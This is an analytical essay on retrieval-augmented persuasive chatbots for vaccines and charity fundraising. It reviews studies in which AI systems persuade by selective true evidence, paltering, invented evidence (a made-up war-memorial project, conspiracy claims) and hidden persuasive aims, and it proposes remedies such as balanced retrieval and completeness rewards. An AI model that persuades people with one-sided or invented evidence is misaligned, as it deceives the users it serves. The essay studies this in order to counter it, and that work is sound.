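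Training people to have better conversations about vaccines does not guarantee higher uptake either. *A Cluster Randomized Trial of a Vaccination Communication Educational Intervention* describes training staff at US veterans' health facilities to discuss vaccines without judging patients. Among 338,718 veterans, COVID-19 vaccination was not significantly higher at the facilities that received the training. But many of these veterans may never have had such a conversation, so the trial is more a test of the training program than of the conversations.

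### A flu chatbot built on official information

*Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Tsang and colleagues, 2025) explains unusually clearly how a health chatbot retrieves evidence. The chatbot, SIV-ChatGPT, answers older people's questions about the seasonal flu vaccine in Hong Kong. It draws on a corpus of questions and answers that the researchers prepared from government websites, published studies and questions older people had asked in earlier projects. Specialists in public health and psychology met several times with five older adults to work on this corpus.

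SIV-ChatGPT searches the entries for matches to the user's question by meaning, as RAP did, and also by keyword. GPT-4o then writes a reply based on the best matches. Using both is sensible for medical questions because a keyword search can match the exact name of a drug or disease, while a search by meaning can find entries relevant to a worry the user describes in everyday words.

Two experts in vaccination behaviour rated the system's answers to 20 questions, and did so again a week later. They scored correctness, clarity and conciseness from 1 to 4. The average was 3.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3, as it would be if nine ratings in ten were a 4 ("completely correct") and the rest were a 3 ("almost correct"). The researchers do not describe what was wrong with the lower-rated answers, so a doctor cannot tell whether an answer lost a point for being slightly too long or for something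 more serious, such as omitting an allergy warning.

Users complained about small print, long replies and a login that some never completed. They did not complain about wrong answers, but they were unlikely to notice any.

By the end of the three-month study, 15 of the 45 people with access to SIV-ChatGPT had received the flu vaccine, compared with 8 of 55 people in a separate survey. The difference is only just statistically significant, and because the researchers did not assign people at random, those who agreed to try the chatbot may have been more interested in vaccination to begin with. The share of the chatbot group who intended to get the vaccine rose from 40% to 67% after a month, although their views of the disease and the vaccine hardly changed.

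All three studies in mainland China and Hong Kong excluded people with known medical reasons not to have the vaccine. That was the right way to protect participants, but it leaves a gap in the safety evidence, because nobody tested whether a chatbot designed to encourage vaccination would identify such people and stop encouraging them.

### When official guidance is outdated or disputed

A retrieved answer can be faithful to its source and still be out of date. To use the French answers in May 2021, Brand and Stafford had to add recent information from British official sources, including news about blood clots and the AstraZeneca vaccine. An independent epidemiologist then checked the text, and participants could read that experts had reviewed it as of 12 May. A chatbot that used the older answers could have had a support rate of 100% without mentioning blood clots.

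Wang, Tsang and colleagues explain how they built their database but describe no procedure for updating it. Their study ran for less than six months, within one vaccination season, so they may not have needed one. A permanent service would need one, because people need a new flu vaccine every year and the arrangements for getting vaccinated can change.

Downloading the official pages again at regular intervals works only if the new versions are better than the old ones. National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism, which had stated that studies show "no link", and added claims that scientists had long since debunked. According to Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025), the new text suggests that vaccines may cause autism.

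A chatbot might check its claims against the CDC's website, as PersuaBot's health version did with the pages on respiratory viruses. If a parent had asked it about autism before the CDC changed its page, the statement that studies show no link with vaccines would have passed the check. After the change, that statement could fail and a reply that raised doubts about vaccines could pass, while the support rate might stay the same. A chatbot with a saved copy of the old page would still give the right answer about autism, but relying on saved copies would also have kept the news about AstraZeneca out of its corpus.

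Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that many American pediatricians feel they can no longer send families to the CDC for trustworthy information, and that some are writing their own. The US government's chatbot is not a reliable alternative. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician Céline Gounder describes asking it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. It got some right and some wrong.

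Leesa Lin, the Chinese HPV trial's senior author, told DW that parents trusted the chatbot particularly when credible health institutions introduced it. That trust makes both sound guidance and errors more persuasive.

A builder could include guidance from several countries' health agencies and from medical associations, and have a specialist review any page that starts to contradict the others. Some contradictions would be harmless, since countries offer vaccines at different ages and through different services. Sehgal and colleagues gave each parent the leaflet from her own country, and a chatbot would also need to know where the person lives. But whether vaccines cause autism does not depend on the country, so new text that disagrees with the other sources about that should stay out of the corpus until somebody has checked it against the studies.

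## Does retrieval supply better material for one-sided argument?

Retrieval can make a one-sided argument stronger by supplying true, specific evidence for the persuader's side and removing errors that a fact-checker might have caught. The vaccine databases mostly avoid this problem because specialists reviewed them and most of the evidence supports one side. Charities, political campaigns and sellers have more to gain from omitting unfavorable evidence.

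### How a one-sided reply passes every check

The objection concerns decisions that the persuader controls. Whoever builds the system chooses the corpus and can fill it with the organisation's own pages. The model then writes queries that presuppose the conclusion, as when PersuaBot searched for inspiring stories of children whom the charity had saved. If a search finds no support for an appeal, the system replaces it with another. Every claim may then have a supporting passage, giving a support rate of 100%, even though the system never searched for evidence against the conclusion.

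Dropping unsupported appeals prevents falsehoods, but it also hides how many appeals failed. If the model generates twenty reasons to donate and the corpus supports six, the user hears some of the six and never learns about the other fourteen. Some of those may have failed only because the corpus has gaps. Still, the selection distorts the picture, as it would if a scientist ran twenty experiments and accurately reported only the six that worked.

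When a participant worried about donations being misused, PersuaBot cited the charity's independently audited accounts and the 85% of spending that went to program services. Its search query was probably fair, because PersuaBot handles users' questions separately from its own appeals. But it could search only the charity's website, which is unlikely to list cases of misuse.

The figure should reassure her only to the extent that she would be less likely to hear it if somebody were misusing the money. If a local official stole supplies from a program, the accounts might still list their cost under program services, so a charity with that problem could report 85% almost as easily as one without it. The answer is specific and supported, but barely relevant to her question. Furumai and colleagues present the exchange as a success in which checked figures convinced a worried user.

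Much of the omission probably happens before the model writes its reply. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 language models 160 invented scenarios, such as a decision about a financial product, each with three facts in favour and three against. In one version, the model prepared a neutral summary for the person deciding. In the other, it worked for an organisation that wanted a particular outcome, such as more sign-ups.

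When given the persuasive goal, the models still included 98.5% of the unfavourable facts, compared with 99.6% in the neutral version. The presentation changed more. All 12 models described the facts in ways that better suited the goal, for example by turning a maximum of $8,900 into "just $8,900", and 11 of them moved favourable facts significantly closer to the beginning.

A model that receives both sides will therefore usually mention both, at least when it has only six facts to summarise. A fundraising chatbot with dozens of passages and room for 75 words would have to leave most of them out, and the experiment does not show which it would keep. If the builder supplies only favourable pages, the model has no unfavourable facts to include.

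### Three passages out of ten

A small calculation shows how far true evidence can mislead. Suppose that ten passages discuss whether a charity's program works, and all ten are true. Five favour the program and five count against it. Each favourable passage doubles the odds that the program works, and each unfavourable one halves them:

odds after reading = odds before × 2^*f* × (1/2)^*u*

Here *f* is the number of favourable passages a donor reads and *u* is the number of unfavourable ones. She starts with no opinion, so her odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. If she reads all ten passages, her odds are 1 × 32 × 1/32 = 1, so she stays at 50%. If a chatbot shows her only three favourable passages and she takes them at face value, her odds become 8 to 1, or 89%. She is then 39 percentage points more confident than the full evidence justifies, even though every claim she read was true.

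The formula assumes the passages are independent. Three pages of a charity's website might all rely on the same evaluation, and a donor who counted them separately would be even further off.

A donor who knew how the chatbot picked the passages should change her mind much less. Suppose each passage has a two-in-three chance of being favourable if the program works, and a one-in-three chance if it does not. The chatbot shows three favourable passages whenever it can find them. With ten to choose from, it will find three 99.7% of the time if the program works and 70.1% of the time if it does not. Seeing three favourable passages should therefore multiply her odds that the program works by only 0.997 / 0.701, or 1.42, which raises her estimate from 50% to 59%.

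| Passages to choose from | Chance of finding three favourable ones if the program works | Same chance if it does not work | What the donor should believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29.6% | 3.7% | 89% |
| 5 | 79.0% | 21.0% | 79% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 70.1% | 59% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 50% |

Retrieval gives the persuader more passages to choose from, while the reply stays about the same length. As the collection grows, three favorable passages become weaker evidence, but they look the same to the donor. This is true whether the chatbot selects the passages or the charity did so earlier by deciding what to put on its website.

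### Expecting the worst from silence

A well-known argument in economics implies that a sensible listener should be hard to mislead with one-sided argument. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but cannot misstate them. If he withholds something, the buyer assumes it is at least as bad as it really is, so he does best by disclosing everything.

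Suppose charities drill wells, and each knows whether 90%, 70%, 50% or 30% of its wells still work after three years. The four results are equally common. If no charity published its result, donors would assume the average, 60%, so charities with 90% or 70% would gain by publishing. Donors would then infer that the silent charities had 50% or 30% and assume the average, 40%, so those with 50% would publish too. Only charities with 30% would have no reason to publish, and donors would infer their result from their silence.

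Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* facts, a case closer to that of a chatbot with a word limit. The salesman reports the *k* most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. She learns less than she would from the full record, but she allows for his selection.

Both results depend on the buyer knowing that the salesman has more facts. Milgrom acknowledges that in the first model she can, in effect, verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests that others study the case where the buyer cannot tell how many facts the salesman has.

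Someone talking to a persuasive chatbot usually has exactly this problem. She does not know what the corpus contains, or whether anybody ever surveyed the wells. Suppose that half of the charities have never done a survey and donors cannot tell which half. Silence may now mean a bad result, or it may mean that there is no result, in which case 60% is still the best guess. If charities with results of 50% and 30% keep quiet, a donor who reasons perfectly should put a silent charity at 53%:

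(0.5 × 60 + 0.125 × 50 + 0.125 × 30) / 0.75 = 53.3

A charity whose survey shows 50% now does better by hiding it. The donor has made no mistake, but she can no longer take a charity's silence as proof of the worst result.

Real people are also less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. A donor who has one conversation with a chatbot gets no such feedback.

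*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes a game in which senders had two attributes to disclose instead of one. The senders expected that disclosing only one would make receivers suspicious about the other, so they disclosed more unfavourable information, but receivers did not become more suspicious. Similarly, a donor who hears what share of the money goes to programs may not wonder why nobody has mentioned the programs' results.

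*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to retrieval. A sender saw the colour of an urn and the letters on some balls drawn from it. In a red urn, 45% of the balls had an A, compared with 10% in a yellow one. The sender could show a receiver at most one ball in some versions and up to three in others. Receivers did better by guessing the colour accurately, while senders earned more when receivers thought the urn was more likely to be red.

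The 414 student participants selected their evidence much as the theory predicts. The researchers scored the letters from 4 for an A to 1 for a D, and counted a ball that the sender held back as a D. When senders could show three balls, the average score was 2.27 if they had three to choose from and 3.54 if they had 50. A minority of senders held back their best balls when the urn was yellow, apparently because they disliked deceiving people.

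Receivers became more sceptical as senders had more balls to choose from, but not sceptical enough. They made larger mistakes about selected or concealed evidence than about unselected evidence. Overall, selection distorted their guesses more than concealment did, because senders selected evidence far more often than they concealed it. The receivers knew how many balls the sender had seen, and they played 30 rounds with feedback after each. People who don't know the size of a chatbot's corpus, or even that it has one, are likely to do worse.

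### Arguing for a conspiracy theory with true claims

The urn game involves no conversation, and its players know the rules. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could talk people into conspiracy theories. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The model then argued for or against it. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

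In one experiment, GPT-4o had permission to invent evidence. In the next, its instructions required accurate and truthful arguments. An AI checker with web search scored the claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted those below 40 as false:

| GPT-4o's instructions | False claims, arguing for the theory | Rise in belief | False claims, arguing against it | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
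| May invent evidence | 22.8% | 11.9 | 4.5% | 12.9 |
| Must be truthful | 5.9% | 4.55 | 4.0% | 11.0 |

The truth instruction cut the effect of arguing for a theory by almost two-thirds. The effect of arguing against one fell only slightly, and that drop was not statistically significant.

The figure of 4.55 points combines conversations in which the truthful model promoted its assigned theory with those in which it did not. The model failed to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model complied, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, or roughly 7.6 points. Of the 7.4 points lost overall, about four came from weaker arguments and three from conversations in which the model did not argue its assigned side.

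Costello and colleagues think the truthful model still worked by paltering. It could pick out suggestive facts, leave out context, or combine true claims so that they implied something false. For example, it is true that governments have seeded clouds from aircraft and that aircraft leave long white trails across the sky, but together these facts suggest that the trails come from a secret spraying program.

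Paltering probably does not explain the whole remaining effect, because the conversations still contained some false claims. With about 12 checkable claims each and a false-claim rate of 5.9%, they averaged about 0.7 false claims. However, belief also rose by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter of the truthful model's conversations. When the model could invent evidence, belief rose by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations, almost as much as the average for that experiment.

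The researchers tested the truthful and standard models in separate experiments with different participants, whose average ages were 48 and 59. They did not preregister the truthful version separately, so they call its results exploratory. But age did not reliably predict how much people's views changed, and the difference between the two versions is large.

Persuaders who are free to lie seldom limit themselves to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports on people and language models who tried to steer others towards particular answers. They paltered without also making false statements in only 51 of 3,563 conversations (1.4%). The researchers note that misleading statements are especially hard to identify, so the true number may be higher. More importantly, a system that removes false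 claims leaves paltering as the main way to mislead.

Costello and colleagues also tested four newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points with 40.7% of its claims false, while Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 points with 88.6% false. These models differ in many other ways, but making more false claims does not guarantee a larger effect. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

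### What carries over to retrieval

The truthful version of GPT-4o was told to be accurate but had no corpus to search, so the experiment did not test retrieval, and its percentages may not apply to a system like PersuaBot. But it does show that a persuader can raise belief in a mostly false set of theories while making mostly true claims. This risk should carry over to systems that retrieve evidence, because readers see the same words whether the facts came from a search or from training.

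Nobody has run the same experiment with a retrieval system, so the effect could be larger or smaller. A search might find more specific and suggestive facts than the model can remember, or the corpus might contain very little that helps.

The model's tendency to argue against its assigned side is less likely to carry over to a fundraising system. GPT-4o's training data included evidence against these conspiracy theories, and the model sometimes presented it when told to be truthful. A system that writes only from favourable pages would not be given the opposing evidence. A model is also less likely to resist asking for donations than promoting a conspiracy theory. The 64% is therefore a better guide for a fundraising system than the overall figure of 4.55 points.

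The instruction also required the model to aim for logical as well as factual accuracy, so a misleading combination of true facts would break the rule. But that combination would pass PersuaBot's check, which only compares each claim with the retrieved passages.

### Advocacy in the open

An openly persuasive chatbot is better than one that pretends to be neutral. Its defenders could reasonably argue that advocacy is legitimate when people know they are hearing it, since nobody expects a fundraiser or a defence lawyer to argue the other side. But a court also hears from the prosecution, whereas a person alone with a chatbot hears only one side.

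Disclosure can make up for this only if it changes how people respond to the evidence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning that a language model may be following a prompt to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, participants then talked to a model that tried to change their views on housing policy or another political subject.

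The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% on average. That percentage depends on how the researchers combined the experiments. The combined reduction in points was 2.1, about a quarter of the average 8.4-point change without a warning. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would argue for, but this made no significant difference.

Even the larger reduction would be too small in the example of the ten passages. A donor who reacted half as strongly to the three favourable passages would move from 50% to about 69%, when she should move only to 59% given how the chatbot chose them. She also can't learn from the warning what the chatbot left out, so if nine of the ten passages had favoured the charity, the same discount could leave her too sceptical.

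### How far does the truth limit a persuader?

Another reply with some merit is that a persuader who must stick to true evidence cannot argue for just anything. When a simulated user asked GPT-3.5 about the charity's work on military history, the model invented a project to restore a war memorial. A working claim check would have stopped that appeal. The truth instruction also weakened the case for conspiracy theories far more than the case against them.

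Arguing for a true position may help a persuader even when they are free to lie. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguing for one moved 7% that far. In their last experiment, people who heard the case against a theory became much less willing to post in support of it online, while hearing the case for it had little effect on what people would post.

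The more evidence a persuader can choose from, the less a ban on lying limits them. In the urn game, a sender with a yellow urn wants to show three As. The chance of having at least three is 0.1% with three balls, 7% with ten and 89% with 50.

Farina and colleagues calculated the predicted correlation between the receiver's guess and the urn's true colour when senders can show three balls and both players reason perfectly. It is 0.70 when the sender has three balls to choose from, 0.85 with ten and 0.24 with 50. Some choice helps at first, because a sender with a red urn can usually find three As while a sender with a yellow urn usually cannot. With 50 balls, almost every sender can find three As, so they are weak evidence that the urn is red.

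Checking that each claim is true limits a persuader most when few true facts even appear to support the conclusion. It limits a large charity much less, because some of its thousands of projects will have gone well whatever the average result, and a search can find them. A well-documented success story is good evidence that one project worked, but poor evidence about the project that the next donation will fund.

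### Asking hard questions

A conversation also lets people ask about what the persuader left out, which they cannot do with a leaflet. This is an advantage if the corpus contains the answer. The Chinese database on the HPV vaccine covered common rumours as well as the case for vaccination, so parents who asked about a rumour could get a reviewed answer. The participant who asked PersuaBot about misused donations could get only information that the charity had published.

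In another PersuaBot conversation, a sceptical simulated user heard that Charity Navigator, which rates charities, had given Save the Children four stars out of four, and asked what would stop the chatbot from lying about this. PersuaBot replied that Charity Navigator had awarded the charity 16 four-star ratings. An outside rating is better evidence than the charity's own praise, but PersuaBot did not mention how many ratings the charity had received overall, or whether the ratings measured what its programs achieved.

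People also need to know enough to ask the right question. A donor who has never heard that wells often break down may not ask how long they last. Even in court, where lawyers can investigate before they question anyone, questioning may not repair selective evidence. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a lawyer who questions an opponent to persuade the court that the opponent withheld relevant information, and find that without appropriate safeguards, such questioning makes the court's decisions worse.

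A direct question can still help by revealing that evidence is missing. If a donor asks how many wells still work after three years and the chatbot answers that it is not sure, she should become somewhat more doubtful, as Milgrom's buyer would, because a charity with an excellent result would probably have published it. This only works if the chatbot says that it has no answer. When PersuaBot was asked about misuse, it offered a related figure instead.

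## What can designers do about one-sided evidence?

Checking claims one at a time cannot catch evidence that a persuader has left out. A designer can make the system search for that evidence, train the model to include it, tell people what the chatbot is trying to do, or give them a way to check its replies. Researchers have tested versions of all these remedies, though mostly outside persuasive conversation.

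### Searching for both sides

PersuaBot searches for material that suits an appeal the model has already made. A designer could add a query for the best evidence against that appeal. Before saying that 97% of the wells passed inspection, the chatbot in the wells example would have to search for how many later broke down.

An ordinary search may not find both sides. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (2026) cites one test in which search models favoured supporting passages (about 58.5%) and another in which they covered every perspective in only 40% of cases.

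In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a system that deliberately selects passages from both sides. For each of 42 controversial topics, they added documents arguing for only one side to a corpus of about 52,000 documents. Two reviewers checked 252 of the 588 documents written for the experiment and concluded that the supplied sources backed the claims in all 252. Claude Opus 4.8 then answered 210 questions, using five retrieved passages for each. Another model scored every answer as +1 (in favour), 0 (neutral) or −1 (against), and the stance score is the average.

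The remedy has two parts. A small classifier labels the top 20 search results by stance, and the system picks two passages in favour, two against and one neutral, going as far as the 50th result if one kind is missing. A prompt also warns the model that its passages may be unbalanced and tells it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side. The table shows the stance scores when the added documents made up about 19% of the debate documents on each topic:

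| Remedy | Added documents all in favour | Added documents all against |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Prompt only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced passages only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

A score of +0.373 means that about 78 more of the 210 answers were in favour than against. The prompt had little effect by itself, since it cannot supply missing evidence. Balancing the passages produced most of the improvement and added little time, since running the classifier on a graphics processor took about 1.5% as long as writing the answer.

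However, the model in this experiment was answering questions, not trying to persuade anyone. An answer with a score near zero is no use to a fundraiser, so a persuasive system would have to retrieve both sides and still argue for one.

Showing equal numbers of passages from each side is also fair only when the evidence is about equally divided. Suppose that eight of ten passages support a charity's program and two count against it. By the formula used earlier, a donor who starts at 50% and reads all ten should end up 98% sure that the program works (odds of 64 to 1). Reading two passages from each side would leave her at 50%. This matters less for the questions Yang and colleagues chose, which have no widely accepted answer. But the same rule would make it look like an open question whether vaccines cause autism, when it is settled. A persuader might do better to include the strongest contrary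 passage and say how much evidence there is on each side.

### Telling the model to look for contrary evidence

A persuasive system begins with a conclusion, which can distort its search even when the corpus contains both sides. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied a similar problem by suggesting a wrong answer to models before they searched. They invented small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so the models could not rely on memory. In some trials, the user named the wrong person, admitted being unsure and asked the model to check.

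The suggestion lowered accuracy by 15 to 44 percentage points in six of the nine models with usable results. Three Claude models were unaffected. GPT-5.6 Luna, whose accuracy fell the most, found documents supporting the right answer much less often. MiniMax M2.5 usually found and opened such documents, but still seemed to follow the wrong suggestion in 45% of the trials where it opened one.

The researchers then told the models to search for evidence against their leading answer before replying. Accuracy rose by 30 points in GLM-5 and 23 in Qwen3-Next, but fell by 10.5 in MiniMax, even though it opened contrary documents more often. Designers therefore need to test this instruction on their chatbot's model and check its replies as well as its searches.

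These models were at least supposed to find the right answer, whereas a model that is supposed to win a donation can serve that goal by leaving out contrary evidence it finds. A safer design would give the search for contrary evidence to a separate model that is not given the persuasive goal, just as the critic in the film recommender PC-CRS is not given the user's tastes. The final prompt could then require the reply to include the strongest contrary passage that model finds.

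### Adding independent sources

None of this helps if the corpus contains only the charity's website. When Yang and colleagues' system cannot find enough passages of each kind, it fills the remaining places with the highest-ranked results, which would mostly be favourable on such a website. The designer has to add sources that the charity does not control, such as charity evaluators, academic studies of its programs and news reports. Choosing these sources before reading what they say about the charity would make it harder to pick only the flattering ones.

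Several sources can repeat the same evidence. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers* (2026) reports that paraphrased repetitions can outweigh more varied evidence in a model's answer, and that later passages often fail to override earlier ones. The system should therefore count pages that rely on the same evaluation as one source.

Putting contrary evidence first might also help, but the findings on order are mixed. When Xiao and Yu had models search for and open documents, putting a misleading document first made nearly all the models more likely to adopt the wrong answer. When they gave the models all the evidence in full at the start, they detected an effect of order in only one of ten models. Giving the persuader complete passages together may therefore be safer than letting it decide which search results to open.

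Some systems that combine sources try to resolve disagreements between them before writing. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Evidence-Based Counterspeech Against Health Misinformation* (2025) describes a system that searches both static and changing sources, then has a model summarise the results, remove repetition and resolve conflicts. This is useful when one source is wrong. A donor using a fundraising chatbot, though, needs both the 97% inspection result and the survey showing that only 55% of the wells lasted. Both figures are right, but the same step could remove the survey because they seem to conflict.

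### Saying that the search found nothing

If neither search finds evidence on the donor's question, the chatbot can say so, and it should also say where it looked. "I found no survey of how long the wells last" means little if the chatbot searched only the charity's fundraising pages, but more if it also searched two independent evaluators.

The experiment on the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump showed that a system can admit ignorance and still persuade. Costello and colleagues also found that those cautious conversations reduced belief by 5.6 points more than a list of the known facts did.

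But uncertainty helped the model's case there, because its position was that people should not jump to conclusions. A fundraiser who admits that there is no evidence about a program's results weakens the case for giving. The loss of persuasiveness could be much greater in fundraising, and this experiment cannot show how much greater.

### Stating an objection and answering it

Persuasion researchers have long compared one-sided messages, which give only supporting arguments, with two-sided messages, which also mention opposing ones. In *Persuasive success and normatively desirable argumentative conduct*, O'Keefe (2002) asks whether arguing more openly makes a persuader less successful. For example, an advocate might leave a conclusion unstated, hoping to be more persuasive. His meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, suggest that this does not help. Messages that stated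 their conclusion were slightly more persuasive on average (a correlation of 0.10), as were those that identified their sources (0.07).

A meta-analysis combined 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages, involving 20,111 people. The average correlation with persuasion was −0.002, so mentioning the other side made no overall difference. The results varied widely, and a new comparison could plausibly give a correlation anywhere from −0.28 to +0.27.

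Part of the variation depends on what the message does with the objection. A refutational message states an objection and answers it, while a nonrefutational one states it and leaves it standing. On subjects other than consumer advertising, the two types compare with one-sided messages as follows:

| Type of two-sided message | Credibility | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Refutational | Higher | Higher |
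| Nonrefutational | No significant difference | Lower |

A fundraising chatbot should therefore gain, on average, by raising an objection it can answer. If the charity has started paying local mechanics, the chatbot could say that only 55% of the older wells lasted three years and that the charity now funds repairs. If the charity has changed nothing, the chatbot may have no honest answer, and mentioning the survey will probably reduce donations.

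The average penalty for leaving an objection unanswered appears to be no larger than a correlation of about −0.07. That is three to four points on a 100-point scale if opinions vary as much as they did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment. For a chatbot that moves people by about twelve points, the loss would be noticeable, but most of the effect would remain. However, the penalty estimate comes from prepared messages, and a chatbot's users can raise objections of their own.

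A refutational message can also be one-sided. The persuader can answer an easy objection, such as the cost of sending letters, and ignore the broken wells. The message would then seem more credible without being more complete. To prevent this, the designer should choose objections by how much they would change the donor's decision, whether or not the charity has a good answer.

### Rewarding support

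Training can make a model more likely to include evidence against its own position, but only if the reward favors doing so. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng et al., 2026) describes a system that learns which of 27 strategies to use in conversations about donating. Its reward increases when the other person agrees to give and when they actually donate, and decreases if they change their mind. Training on this reward alone would not encourage a system to mention a problem with the charity. *PersuaRL* (2026) describes an insurance chatbot whose training rewards five qualities, including relevance to the conversation and avoiding repetition, so combining several aims in one reward is already practical.

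An early attempt to reward the use of evidence was RARG, which writes replies to false claims about COVID-19. Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-Driven Retrieval Augmented Response Generation for Online Misinformation*, gave it a corpus of 1.1 million academic articles. A keyword search finds 20 candidates, and a second model ranks them by relevance. A version of Llama 2 then writes a reply based on the best few. It first learned from example replies, and then from this reward:

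reward = *R* + *F* + *P* + α·(*C* + max *E*)

Three small models score the reply for refuting the claim (*R*), being factual (*F*) and being polite (*P*). *C* measures how relevant the reply is to the claim, and *E* measures how closely it matches each retrieved article. α sets the weight of *C* and *E*. Training also penalised the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, a common way to prevent strange text that happens to score well.

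On one set of claims, this training raised the refutation score from 0.922 to 0.965 and the factuality score from 0.944 to 0.967. The score for matching the evidence hardly changed (0.702 to 0.704). Yue and colleagues used only automatic scores, so the results do not show whether the training made the replies more persuasive to people.

The "max" in the formula means that only the article that best matches the reply counts. If a reply closely follows one favourable article, mentioning an unfavourable one does not increase the reward. This may do little harm when a claim is plainly false, but the same reward would teach a fundraising system to use its best source and ignore the rest.

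*Generating Grounded Responses to Counter Misinformation via Learning Efficient Fine-Grained Critiques* (2025) sets a stricter standard for similar replies. Every statement in the reply must be verifiable and backed by the supplied evidence. This would rule out an invented child like Maria, but a reply that uses only part of the evidence could still meet the standard.

### Rewarding completeness as well

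A model can raise its support rate without becoming more informative. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that training for factual precision, the share of claims that are accurate, tends to produce shorter and less detailed answers. If training also rewards detail, a model can score well by giving many accurate facts that have little to do with the question. A persuasive model can also score well by giving relevant, accurate facts from only one side.

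One way to close these loopholes is to decide in advance what a good answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes preparing a checklist of facts for each question before training, and also penalises unnecessary length. For a persuader, the checklist would need to include the most important facts against its case. A simple reward might then be:

reward = success + support + *w* · completeness

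Here, support is the support rate, completeness is the share of the checklist that the reply covers, and *w* is its weight. Suppose the donor asks whether the wells last, and the checklist contains the 97% inspection result and the 55% survey result. With invented numbers for how well each reply persuades, the scores might be:

| Reply | Success | Support | Completeness | Reward if *w* = 0 | Reward if *w* = 1 |
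|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charity works in ten countries | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 97% passed inspection | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 97% passed, and every well lasts | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 97% passed, but 55% worked after three years | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

If the reward included only support, three of the replies would tie, including the one that avoids the question. Adding success makes the selective reply score highest. The complete reply scores highest only if *w*, the weight on completeness, is above 0.4, because it scores 0.2 lower on success and 0.5 higher on completeness. The designer has to accept that loss of success in advance, because a smaller weight would still teach the model to leave out the survey.

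The checklist should come from someone who has searched beyond the charity's own pages and does not gain from the donations. Training would also need a way to check whether the reply makes each fact clear. Otherwise the model might learn to mention the survey so vaguely that few donors would understand.

In the Old Bailey experiment, the penalty for misleading and coercive strategies also limited how persuasive the prosecutors became. That penalty did not reward completeness, so adding a reward for completeness could limit persuasiveness by more or less than the penalty did.

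### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Designers can also warn people that the chatbot may give them only one side. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether telling people this is enough to reduce persuasion. They used the same chatbot for all 1,500 participants and varied only what people saw before the chat and around the chat window.

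One group saw no notice. A second group had to spend at least ten seconds on a page with a card saying they would be talking to an AI, and a banner repeated this during the chat. The third group's card added that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion" and named the position it would defend. The card also quoted some of the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim.

| What people saw | Participants | Average rise in support for the policy (points out of 100) |
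|---|---|---|
| No notice | 509 | 12.6 |
| Notice that it was an AI | 494 | 13.1 |
| The same notice, plus its aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

The plain AI notice made no meaningful difference, probably because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. In every group, 98% or 99% said so afterwards. Revealing the aim reduced the effect by 6.8 points compared with the plain notice (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who knew the aim wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no notice. They also reported arguing more against the chatbot in their heads.

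The disclosure hurt the campaign's image too. Compared with people who saw the plain notice, those who knew the aim rated the chatbot about five points colder on a 100-point scale, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Some of this may have been a reaction to the secrecy, since the card revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal. An openly persuasive chatbot would have no such instructions to reveal, so disclosure might hurt its image less. The experiment disclosed the aim, the method and the secrecy together, so it cannot separate their effects.

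This reduction is much larger than the 2.1 points from the general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested, perhaps because the card described this particular chatbot. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which chatbots had been especially persuasive, and they caution that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices. In a real campaign, people could also ignore the chatbot.

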